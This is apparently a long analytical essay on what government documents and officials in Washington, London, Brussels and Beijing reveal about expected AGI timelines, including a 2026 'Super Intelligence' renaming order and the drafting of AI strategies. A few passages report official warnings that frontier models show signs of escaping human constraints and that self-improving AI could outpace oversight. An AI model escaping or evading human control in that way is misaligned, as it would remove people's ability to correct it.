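The administration also had no single policy on Mythos yet, and its actions toward Anthropic conflicted. It was defending in court its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which it had imposed because the company would not change its Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models. Platformer reported that some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while others were expanding agencies' access to them.

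Mythos alarmed people because of what it could already do to software, so officials' fear of it doesn't reveal when they expected AGI. One official could have thought the model was dangerous and AGI was twenty years away, while another saw it as a sign that AGI was close, and both would have supported reviewing models before release. The reporting from that spring doesn't show how many officials held each view.

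Officials who spoke on the record that autumn showed no clear sign of having changed their views. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Kratsios addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), he argued, much as he had before, against new international structures that could constrain innovation. He also highlighted American work on model testing and cybersecurity, which fits the new concern but was already in the plan he had signed the year before.

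### The order of 29 September 2026

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would "officially" change the name of AI because the existing one made the technology seem "fake". The same day, before any order was issued, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed the bureau in charge of American missions to the UN and similar bodies. He told staff to change every reference to AI in their documents and positions, and to use "SI" from then on. Lee (2026) obtained the email and reported it in *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*.

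Trump then asked his followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation. If "superior intelligence" had won, agencies would presumably be using that term now, and few people would read it as a forecast.

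On 29 September he signed the order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires executive departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts, as far as the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording. Stanciuc also described two pages that Trump posted from the document, the second signed by Trump and six technology leaders, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

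The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same legal meaning that artificial intelligence already had in federal law, under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It includes spam filters and software that recommends films. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a professional association of privacy and AI governance specialists, Dickey called the immediate change linguistic and pointed out that organisations would now have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems.

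The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to submit proposed legislation with a new federal definition of "Super Intelligence", along with possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still used the borrowed definition.

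His proposal could make government documents a good deal more informative about timelines. If Congress adopted a definition with a threshold of ability, such as performing better than experts in most fields, officials would have to judge whether particular systems had reached it, and their documents would start to show how close they thought systems were to it. If the new definition kept the old scope, it would still cover the spam filter. Wiley expected Kratsios's Security Council speech to supply the basis for any changes. The themes it lists from that speech are growth, science, competitiveness, testing and the promotion of American technology, and they don't include a threshold of ability.

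### How agencies used the new name

The Justice Department quickly told employees to use the new words in public communications and official records, in a memo of 6 October from Trent McCotter, the acting deputy attorney general (Goudsward, 2026, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The instruction also covered court filings "when appropriate". Since the statutes that prosecutors cite still use "artificial intelligence", one filing could contain both terms for the same thing.

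Two days later Trump posted that anyone who still used the old name was "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, noted that the White House itself was still using it. The White House web page that contains the order has a menu link called "Lead the World in AI".

On 20 October, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that an internal cable had extended Drager's instruction from one bureau to the whole State Department. The cable covers emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but preserves legal language and historical records. A State Department paper from 2025 should therefore still have its original wording, which helps anyone comparing documents over time.

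By December, Giella found that officials were mostly complying but that the results were uneven. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an AI supply-chain initiative, described it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, announced that it was updating its communications, according to Wiley.

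The pattern is what one would expect if staff were replacing a word. If the Energy Department had changed its estimate of what its systems could do, the projects that got the new name should differ in some way from those that kept the old one. The old name mostly survived in project titles and acronyms, which are a nuisance to change.

### What the new name implies about timing

The order arguably supports a stronger reading. Trump wrote in it that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that their progress increasingly marks "a new era of Super Intelligence". This is a stronger claim about capability than anything in the Action Plan. Taken literally, it also means that the new era has already begun.

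But the order's own definition rules out the literal reading. Superintelligence in the ordinary sense has to surpass the best humans, whereas "Super Intelligence" includes every system that the law called AI the day before. The order sets no test that a system must pass to qualify, so no future event could show that the claim was early or late. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate, but even a sincere aspiration need not come with a timeline.

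Trump later explained the new name by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super," in remarks on 4 December that Giella quotes. He added that sometimes it might be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". This may be a real worry about powerful systems, and it's more than he conveyed by calling the old name fake. But he was speaking about the technology's power in general, and he gave no year, odds or particular ability.

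The renaming makes it easy to misread government texts as signs that officials expect superintelligence. Suppose an agency writes in 2027 that it will "use Super Intelligence to process benefit claims by 2029". That could look like a forecast that superintelligence will exist within two years, when the agency may only be planning to buy better software for sorting forms. A chart of how often the term appears in federal documents would jump in October 2026 because agencies were told to use it.

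Earlier uses of the word by the same administration have the opposite problem. When Sacks wrote in August 2025 that a "single superintelligence" was not capturing all the value, he was using the word in its ordinary sense, to describe something that had not happened. His sentence and an agency's web page from November 2026 are about different things, so comparing them can give the misleading impression that the White House has abandoned its scepticism.

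Politicians outside the executive branch still use "superintelligence" in its ordinary sense. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would use the new name only for frontier models close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". The term would then again indicate how advanced a system is. In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which under the definition in Trump's order would include ordinary AI such as spam filters.

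## Britain, the European Union and China

In Washington, the firmest forecasts of powerful AI came from people who had left government. Britain's technology secretary and prime minister and the president of the European Commission made their forecasts while in office, so these were not views they formed after leaving. Outsiders trying to learn what Chinese officials think have little to rely on except official texts.

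### Kyle and the British AI plan

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary from July 2024 to September 2025, predicted that AGI would arrive before the 2029 election, according to The Spectator Australia. The magazine's one-sentence report, published after Liz Kendall had replaced him, neither quotes him nor gives the date of his remark. He may have said that AGI would come, that it probably would, or that Britain should be ready in case it did. The magazine also defined AGI as AI models that "outstrip humans in every area", which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual definition of AGI. If that definition was the journalist's own, Kyle's forecast may have been much more modest than it looks.

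His other remarks suggest that he worried about powerful AI but didn't claim to see far ahead. At a conference in Munich he warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, published when he changed jobs. He also told PoliticsHome that he had sat with the people building frontier models and that none of them could say what their technology would do "in three months' time". That doesn't rule out a forecast for 2029, since people can be confident about a trend without knowing what next quarter's model will do, but it gave him good reason to hedge any date he gave.

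Kyle had commissioned the government's main AI policy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, from the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford in July 2024. The government published it with a formal response on 13 January 2025. Kyle's written statement that day, published in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), was about economic growth, good jobs and better lives across the country. In the House of Commons he called AI "the technology set to define our shared future economic and social progress" (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2025). These statements are compatible with almost any AGI timeline, as is the opening of Trump's Action Plan six months later.

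Clifford's plan is more specific. It forecasts that if progress continued at the rate of the previous five years, AI would be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029, the same year Kyle reportedly gave. The plan's forecast is conditional and concerns AI's effects, whereas Kyle apparently predicted a capability. Even so, the two are closer than Buchanan's interview and Biden's memorandum, because they give the same date. Ministers accepted nearly all of the plan's recommendations, but agreeing to build more computing capacity, for example, doesn't commit them to Clifford's forecast.

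Kyle did not mention AGI in his speeches that summer. Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle's speech at Giant Ideas*, told an audience on 16 June about data centres in former industrial areas and a chatbot for the government's website. Two weeks later, according to the government's text of *Peter Kyle's speech at CityWeek 2025*, he told financial firms that AI differed from earlier technologies in its "sheer speed". He then said he wanted to train 7.5 million workers to use AI by 2030, and complained that 52 percent of the public's dealings with the state still involved things like opening envelopes and answering telephones. He promised that government would not work that way by "2030, 2035".

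Kyle's speeches show that he didn't treat early AGI as settled when he explained the government's policy. He mentioned 2035 as a date for getting rid of envelopes, which a minister would have little reason to do if he were sure that AI would outstrip humans in every area by 2029. The speeches are limited evidence of when he expected AGI, though, because he was speaking to bankers and investors about adoption, and training workers makes sense for anyone who thinks AGI might be late.

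After Kyle left the department, ministers discussed AGI more directly. On 21 January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered a written question about what the government was doing to make AGI safe. In the reply, published as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI, but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". On 3 February the government told the House of Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. In the same exchange, which Westminster Brief published, a member said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. The government's planning assumption was much like Sullivan's, but Narayan stated it in a formal answer to Parliament and used the term AGI.

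### Burnham's tipping point

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question prime ministers about policy. The Prime Minister's Office published an account the same afternoon, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Burnham warned that AI was advancing towards systems that "could build themselves without human control" and that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Neither Biden's memorandum nor Trump's Action Plan is as alarming about the near future.

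Burnham was describing *recursive self-improvement*. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which the British government's AI testing body published that day, defines this as the full automation of AI research and development, with no need for human intervention. AI that is better at research would build better AI, which would be better still at research. The primer said companies were already handing much of the coding and experimentation to AI, while people still set priorities and judged the results. It said that how far and how fast automation would go was uncertain, and that there were reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

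The institute had also written to Burnham on 29 November, and he had the letter published ten minutes after his office's account. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham told the committee that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

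The warning grew stronger as it passed from the experts to the press office and then to the prime minister. The press office wrote that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development might involve little or no human input. In Burnham's prepared quotation, the world "is approaching" a tipping point. In the committee room, he said, "We're at the tipping point", and that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report. "We're at the tipping point" sounds stronger than his full remarks, because he went on to say only that the technology "could" tip into causing significant harm.

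Burnham didn't predict AGI or give a year. Recursive self-improvement might lead to AGI quickly, but the institute's caution about a slowdown applies here too. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit that November. The G20's calendar set that date, so it doesn't show that he thinks there is at least a year to spare.

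A press notice about a committee hearing also carries much less weight than a national strategy. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the institute's letter is dated Sunday, and the warning went out on Monday. A strategy usually goes through months of clearance, which this text can't have had. It is still an official publication, and it commits the government to specific steps, including a cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham.

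Outsiders can compare Burnham's warning with the advice behind it, which they can't do for any of the American statements. He had a written assessment from the British institute, whose staff test frontier models, and the public could read it within the hour. The institute is unusually well placed to give such advice, with a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to ABC News. Its judgement could still be wrong, and Burnham had also heard from two company heads.

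### Von der Leyen's forecast and its sources

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, had made a bolder claim eighteen months earlier. The National (2025) reported that she told the annual EU budget conference in May 2025 that, during talks on the existing budget, AI had been expected to "approach human reasoning" only around 2050. She continued, "now we expect this to happen already next year".

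That forecast, for 2026, is closer than anything Buchanan or Sullivan gave, and it comes from the serving head of the institution that enforces the EU's AI law. It is also vague, because "approach" sets no threshold and human reasoning is only one part of what AGI would require. She was speaking at a conference on the EU's next seven-year budget, where the remark illustrated how badly outdated a long-term plan can become. She may not have meant it as a considered forecast, but she said "we", which presents it as an institution's expectation.

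Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), asked the Commission what evidence it had for the statement and eventually got a reply. On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). L'Indipendente's *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reported that more than 200 academics had signed it within days.

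The signatories wrote that the Commission's disclosure, which followed "a lengthy process", showed that its president had relied on statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to the text reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that they wanted the Commission to examine such claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence. They also argued that an institution will find it harder to regulate AI companies if it repeats what they tell it.

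The critics have much the better case on the narrow question of whether the claim had an analytical basis inside the Commission. If the Commission had done its own assessment, it would have had every reason to produce it when challenged. Instead, it pointed to three executives whose companies profit if governments expect powerful AI soon. The Commission has its own scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, that it could ask. An unpublished internal forecast could still exist, but there's no sign of one.

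The rest of their argument is weaker. They complained that the executives' claims lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast, and the same objection would rule out a prediction that AI would not approach human reasoning until 2050. Executives also have information about unreleased models that outsiders lack. They may exaggerate it and still be closer to the truth than a cautious academic. AI's progress during 2026 has made von der Leyen's statement look much less foolish than it did to the letter's signatories. She still had no analysis to support it in May 2025, though she could have been right, or partly right, by trusting people who happened to be right.

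Her speech can be compared with the AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission had published that April. Most of the plan concerns data centres, data, skills and helping companies to use AI. But Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point to a passage in which the Commission expected the next generation of frontier models "to unlock a leap" in capabilities towards AGI. Neither Biden's memorandum nor Trump's plan contains such a sentence.

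The Commission's strategy and its president both expected a leap in AI, and the president's speech added the date. Shrishak and Birhane see the passage as speculation that has entered policy. It appears in an argument for building very large computing centres, and people seeking money to build them have an incentive to expect a leap. The Commission's confidence also varied with the subject. A strategy on AI in science from later that year, in a text published by the Council of the EU, emphasises technological sovereignty and Europe's strengths in research and "trustworthy AI", aims that would make sense with or without a leap.

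### China's plans and the *Qiushi* essay

Chinese state plans are mostly about putting AI to use. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, that work on AI should be self-reliant and geared to applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "AI Plus" guidelines with targets of more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure adoption, so China could hit both with somewhat better versions of existing software, or miss them even if one of its laboratories built AGI.

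In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, took a very different tone. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could even threaten human survival. Burnham described the same mechanism at the end of that month, but spoke of significant harm rather than extinction.

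*Qiushi* is an official outlet, so its essay does not necessarily show what Chinese leaders privately think. The essay and the AI Plus guidelines are both public texts, written fifteen months apart for different purposes, and they do not contradict each other. A government can want AI agents in nine-tenths of its economy and also fear what a much more capable system might do. It would then probably promote the agents while tightening the rules. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng.

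Officials' private views are harder to learn in China because most of the ways they become public elsewhere are unavailable. Former national security officials don't go on podcasts to discuss what they expected in office. The Politburo releases short summaries of its meetings and no minutes. Reporters can rarely quote unnamed aides, as Axios did in Washington. A request like Shrishak's to the Commission would have failed, because China's disclosure rules cover government agencies and generally leave out Party bodies.

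After a meeting in April 2023, China's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. If the leaders meant the first, they were interested in AGI soon after ChatGPT appeared, but they may have meant systems such as chatbots.

Specialists therefore study who publishes a claim and how it differs from what similar outlets printed before. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who researches Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Editors of the Party's theory journal don't print warnings about human extinction by accident, so the essay is good evidence that the subject has become acceptable at a high level.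 It is much weaker evidence that Xi or anyone else in the Politburo expects an intelligence explosion, and almost no evidence of when they might expect one.

The essay's subject also suggests another motive. In July 2025, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and the more dangerous the technology appears, the stronger the case for international rules that China helps to write. The essay could be entirely sincere and still have been timed for diplomatic reasons.

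### How these cases differ from the American ones

Like the American strategies, the British, European and Chinese ones give no year for AGI. Clifford's plan comes nearest to giving one, with a conditional forecast for 2029. The closest dates came from Kyle, as paraphrased by someone else, and from von der Leyen, in a speech.

But Kyle and von der Leyen made their forecasts in office, so politicians, at least in Europe, don't have to leave government before they can talk publicly about short timelines. Official publications there also went further than the American ones. The Commission included AGI in a strategy, and Burnham's office mentioned a tipping point in a press notice. In China, the alarming statement also appeared in an official text, in *Qiushi*, and there is no franker interview to compare it with.

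The British and European statements are also less independent of each other, and of the American ones, than they seem. Amodei was one of von der Leyen's three sources and one of the two company heads Burnham phoned before his warning. Chhabra works for Amodei's company, and Buchanan recalled AI firms telling the White House that the technology was coming sooner than the White House thought. Several governments that expect powerful AI soon may be repeating what the same few people told them. Britain is a partial exception because Burnham also had advice from an institute that runs its own tests on the models.

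## The view that drafting removes what officials believe

At least some people in the offices that produced Biden's memorandum and Trump's Action Plan expected very capable AI within a few years, yet neither document gives a date for it. One explanation is that drafting usually removes such dates. On this view, the people who draft a strategy can't get approval to say everything they believe, so the published version understates what they expect. This can happen without anyone lying, because many offices can object to a sentence and few have a reason to defend it.

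If ten offices must approve a sentence and each independently has an 80 percent chance of accepting it as written, the chance that all ten will accept it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Real offices share many of the same worries, so the true chance would be higher, but a sentence that most of the government finds acceptable can still easily fail. The White House addressed Biden's memorandum to more than ten offices, including those of the vice president, the heads of eight departments, the budget director and the director of national intelligence.

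### "AGI is likely by 2029"

A White House staffer in early 2025 might believe AGI is near and open the first draft of a national AI strategy with the sentence "AGI is likely by 2029".

A colleague would probably first ask which definition of AGI the staffer is using. Under OpenAI's definition, the sentence means that machines will outperform people at most paid work. Under a purely cognitive definition, a single system in a laboratory would make it true. The agencies have not agreed on a definition, and negotiating one could take as long as the rest of the strategy. So the staffer describes the ability instead: "AI systems able to do most cognitive work are likely by 2029."

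The draft then goes to the agencies for comment. Intelligence officials would dislike the word "likely", which their analytic standards reserve for a probability of 55 to 80 percent. In a national security text it looks like the result of a formal assessment. They would want the word removed if no such assessment exists, and the whole sentence removed if one exists and is classified, because the sentence would reveal the conclusion and perhaps hint at the sources.

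Treasury officials would worry about investors in any company that sells office work, and Labor Department officials would worry about workers asking what the government planned to do for them. The budget office publishes ten-year projections of growth and tax revenue that don't assume any such change, and a reporter would soon notice the discrepancy. Diplomats would point out that the Chinese government will read the sentence too, and may speed up its own work in response. After these objections, the sentence becomes "AI systems may take on a growing share of cognitive work in the coming years."

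In legal review, a lawyer would ask what evidence supports even that. Someone suing an agency for failing to prepare for changes in work could cite a published finding that predicted them, and a company could cite the finding to challenge a rule based on a different forecast. The lawyer would suggest removing the reference to work, so that the sentence reads "AI may continue to become more capable."

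Senior officials also fear being blamed for what they approve. If a strategy predicts AGI by 2029 and it doesn't come, opponents can quote the prediction for years. If the strategy makes no prediction and AGI does come, the official who approved it can point to the preparations it contains. The official therefore has reason to leave the forecast out, even if they think it has a 70 percent chance of being right. But in this example the forecast was cut before the draft reached the official, who approves a bland sentence without knowing what it replaced.

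At publication, the press office could drop the sentence from its summary because it isn't news. This last step can also strengthen a claim. The press summary of Biden's memorandum was slightly firmer than the memorandum, and Burnham's warning was stronger in the committee room than when it came from the experts.

The staffer's final sentence is close to the memorandum's actual wording, that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". Clearance could have produced that wording, but a drafter who was unsure about the future could also have written it on the first try.

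Officials may also leave out a forecast because they can justify the policy without it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said he had arrived at the White House in 2021 with beliefs about AI and computing power that he "couldn't prove to anyone". He then helped to design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which the administration publicly justified by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Buchanan said that the restrictions made sense without any assumption about AGI and that everything in the justification was "completely true". An official who expects AGI soon has good reason to argue this way, because sceptics can then support the policy too. The published reasons can be honest and still leave out something that mattered to the people who wrote them, though Buchanan did not say that this had happened.

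### Clearing the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball, who worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for about four months in 2025, has given the most detailed account of clearance for an American AI strategy. Accounts differ on how much of the Action Plan was his work, but he says he "held the pen" for most of the process, a role that includes deciding what to do when agencies' comments conflict.

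Normally, the White House calls together every agency with a stake in a policy and circulates drafts among them. Ball told Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he avoided this. He sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, with the paragraph that introduced them. If an agency was named in one of five recommendations under a heading, it saw all five. The Commerce Department, which the Plan mentions constantly, saw nearly everything. Ball compared the result to 20 or perhaps 40 small clearance processes running at once. Offices inside the White House received the whole text about a month before release, while the agencies got it at the last minute and could clear only their own parts. He could do this because the Plan only makes recommendations. The executive orders Trump signed with it, which contain commands, went through the usual process.

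Ball's reasons for the unusual procedure support the idea that clearance removes content. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, from August 2025, he said that if everyone in government had commented on everything, "a lot of cool ideas might have gotten squashed". He said he couldn't have put an early draft online because of possible scandals, talks with Congress, trade negotiations and companies that would "freak out". He also said that officials who dislike a colleague's proposal leak it to a newspaper, senior people get angry, and the proposal is dropped. To prepare for objections, he had AI models play the agencies and criticise his text before the agencies saw it.

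But Ball does not describe heavy cutting. He told Statecraft that the late April draft was already about 75 percent similar to the published Plan. He gave much the same chronology on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast with two legal scholars (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). A complete first draft existed on a very small number of computers by early May, and he worked through it with the agencies and the rest of the White House until 23 July. They made recommendations more specific, corrected technical points, argued about whether to do some things at all, and scaled others to the available staff and money. When Rozenshtein asked whether anything had failed for lack of consensus, Ball said that nothing he "deeply cared about and pushed for" had been left out, though he and his colleagues had turned down many other ideas.

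He recorded that interview on his last day in the job, when he had good reason to be gracious, and he declined to repeat what others had said in internal discussions. A 25 percent difference is also large enough to include a deleted sentence. Even so, a drafter who had argued for an AGI forecast and been overruled would probably have answered differently. The agencies also had little opportunity to remove a forecast, because it would most naturally have gone in the introduction, which they did not see until the end. If anyone kept one out, it was most likely another White House office or Ball himself.

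### Writing for readers who would change their minds

In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution recorded about eleven months after the Plan appeared, Ball came close to saying that he had done this himself. He called the task "this strange hermeneutics" (hermeneutics is the study of how to interpret texts). He was writing for the Washington of 2025, and also for the same people in the near future, when they would be "like 30% more AGI pilled than they are today", and later 50 percent more. He hoped they would then reread the Plan "in a totally different way". He accepted that critics could call this five-dimensional chess, but said he hadn't set out to play it.

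Ball's example was the Plan's recommendation that the Pentagon arrange priority access to commercial computing power for use in a national emergency. He said the passage "obliquely references" the military commandeering all the country's data centres in a crisis and linking them together for a purpose he left open. He compared the idea to those of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the government would end up running a project to build superintelligence. Ball thought the Plan's wording was mundane enough that the idea "didn't jump off the page". This is a real example of a drafter choosing dull language for a dramatic idea, but someone who expected only a conventional war with a heavy demand for computing could have made the same recommendation.

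Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that, in hindsight, he would have been more explicit that the Plan was about "generalist agents that can do all kinds of stuff". He would also have liked more on governing AI, including advice on how not to panic when "things will get scary". He gave two reasons why the Plan contained so little on governance. The administration had a "tough Overton window", meaning that people could voice only a narrow range of opinions without political damage. He also thought much of AI governance needed new laws, while the Plan covered only what the executive branch could do without them. Only the political reason supports the view that drafting removes what officials believe.

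He had reason to be cautious. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that prominent people on the right had called the Plan's opening utopian because it mentioned AI unravelling ancient scrolls, which AI had already done. Those readers would probably have been at least as critical of a sentence about AGI by 2029.

Some early readers missed what Ball says he put there. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, read the Plan as competitiveness policy and not as a guide to "navigating a world of superintelligence". Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) criticized the Plan for failing to address AGI. Readers who already worried about powerful AI reacted differently. The blogger Zvi, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, judged the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric", and the first of Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025)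 was the section on testing frontier models for national security risks. This fits Ball's account of two audiences, but it also suggests that the second audience didn't need to wait, because the testing proposals were in plain English from the start.

Hindsight may have made Ball's later account more flattering. In both podcasts in August 2025, he said the Plan's subtext was that America and its institutions could adapt, and he didn't mention a message for later, more convinced readers. By the summer of 2026, Mythos had frightened the White House, and Ball had reason to be proud of having seen it coming. The two accounts are compatible, and Ball says he had publicly predicted dangerous cyber capabilities, but he gave the earlier account closer to the event.

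The bigger difficulty is that Ball himself didn't hold the belief that drafting supposedly removed from the Plan. He told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025 that AGI was "so nebulous as a concept", and that true AGI would need human flexibility and the ability to learn from as few examples as people do. He wasn't sure true AGI was especially close. He expected with high conviction that a "Cognitive Boeing 737" would arrive between 2027 and 2030, meaning a machine that is enormously useful without working the way a brain does, as an airliner is useful without being a bird. Soon after leaving government he told 80,000 Hours that general superintelligence was five to ten years away, "maybe a little bit longer".

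Ball said that a good number of his colleagues thought AI would be hugely transformative and a good number thought it would peter out. The Plan understates what Ball expected, but a Plan that stated his expectations in full would have misrepresented the views of many of the people on whose behalf the White House issued it.

In the same interview, Labenz asked Ball whether officials planned around explicit timelines, such as a 25 percent chance of mass unemployment beginning by 2027. Ball replied that they were quite certain of one timeline, the end of Trump's term on 20 January 2029. He said the default date for planning data centre electricity was between 2028 and 2030. He mentioned no internal odds. He also said the administration had wanted a list of things it could actually do, and did not want to "pretend to Americans" that it could answer the big questions about AI's future. An author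 with that aim might leave out an AGI forecast even if nobody pressed for its removal.

### Delay

Even if nobody removes anything from a text, it can match its authors' beliefs when they write it and lag behind them by the time it comes out, because the technology advanced while the draft was circulating.

Biden's memorandum is a good example because its dates are known. The executive order of 30 October 2023 allowed 270 days for a draft, which made it due on 26 July 2024. The law professor Aram Gavoor mentioned the 270-day deadline on a Lawfare podcast. Biden signed the final text on 24 October. On 12 September, between the due date and the signing, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before answering. It performed much better than earlier models on difficult mathematics and programming, and its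 results improved when it had more time to work on a problem. This gave AI companies a new way to make progress besides training larger models.

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December and announced its much stronger successor, o3, on 20 December. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, the day Biden left office.

Someone who finished a draft in July 2024 therefore did so before any reasoning model was publicly available, although companies may have told some officials what was coming. Someone approving the final text in October could have tried the o1 preview, which was then six weeks old. But to strengthen the forecast at that point, officials would have had to go back to agencies that had already cleared the weaker one. By the time Buchanan spoke to Klein in March 2025, all of these models were out, which may be part of why his forecast sounded more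 confident than the memorandum's.

It is unclear how much the delay explains. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced of AI's importance between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power. He had held that view for years before the memorandum, so delay can't explain why the memorandum leaves it out. In the same interview, while discussing how intelligence agencies might reorganise around AI, he said "the tech wasn't there" in 2023 and 2024. Delay could well explain why he was more confident in 2025 about how soon very capable systems would arrive, even if his basic belief in AI hadn't changed.

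If delay matters, texts that governments write quickly should be closer to what their authors say aloud. Burnham's press notice, written in days rather than months, contains an unusually alarming warning. But quickly written texts also go through less clearance, so the notice fits both explanations equally well.

### Drafts, annexes and two silent administrations

If clearance removes forecasts, early drafts should be bolder than final texts. Ball, whose testimony is the best evidence on this for the Action Plan, doesn't describe an early forecast that was later removed. The theory could still be right if drafters censor themselves, as Ball partly did, because then even first drafts would be cautious. Only private notes and emails would show whether drafters held back forecasts or had none, and officials have reasons not to write them. Ball told Statecraft that the Freedom of Information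 Act, which lets the public request government records, "hugely impacts" what federal employees do and do not say. Because the theory can explain both bold and cautious drafts, it is hard to refute, which should lower confidence in it.

Some of the papers will eventually become available. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting records from Biden's White House in January 2030. However, a president can restrict confidential advice for up to twelve years, and classified material can stay secret for longer.

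Texts that never needed clearance are a rough substitute for drafts. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from a Washington policy organisation, called for several parallel "moonshot" programmes to acquire AGI for national security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan*, from the think tank that Ball joined after leaving government, treated AGI as unlike any earlier technology and as one of three reasons why the Action Plan was urgent. Both papers used the term AGI, which the White House then avoided, plausibly because of clearance or the expectation of it. Clearance seems a weaker explanation for missing dates, because the Foundation for American Innovation had no agencies to satisfy and still wrote that expert opinion on the "imminence and severity" of the risks "varies widely", and recommended humility.

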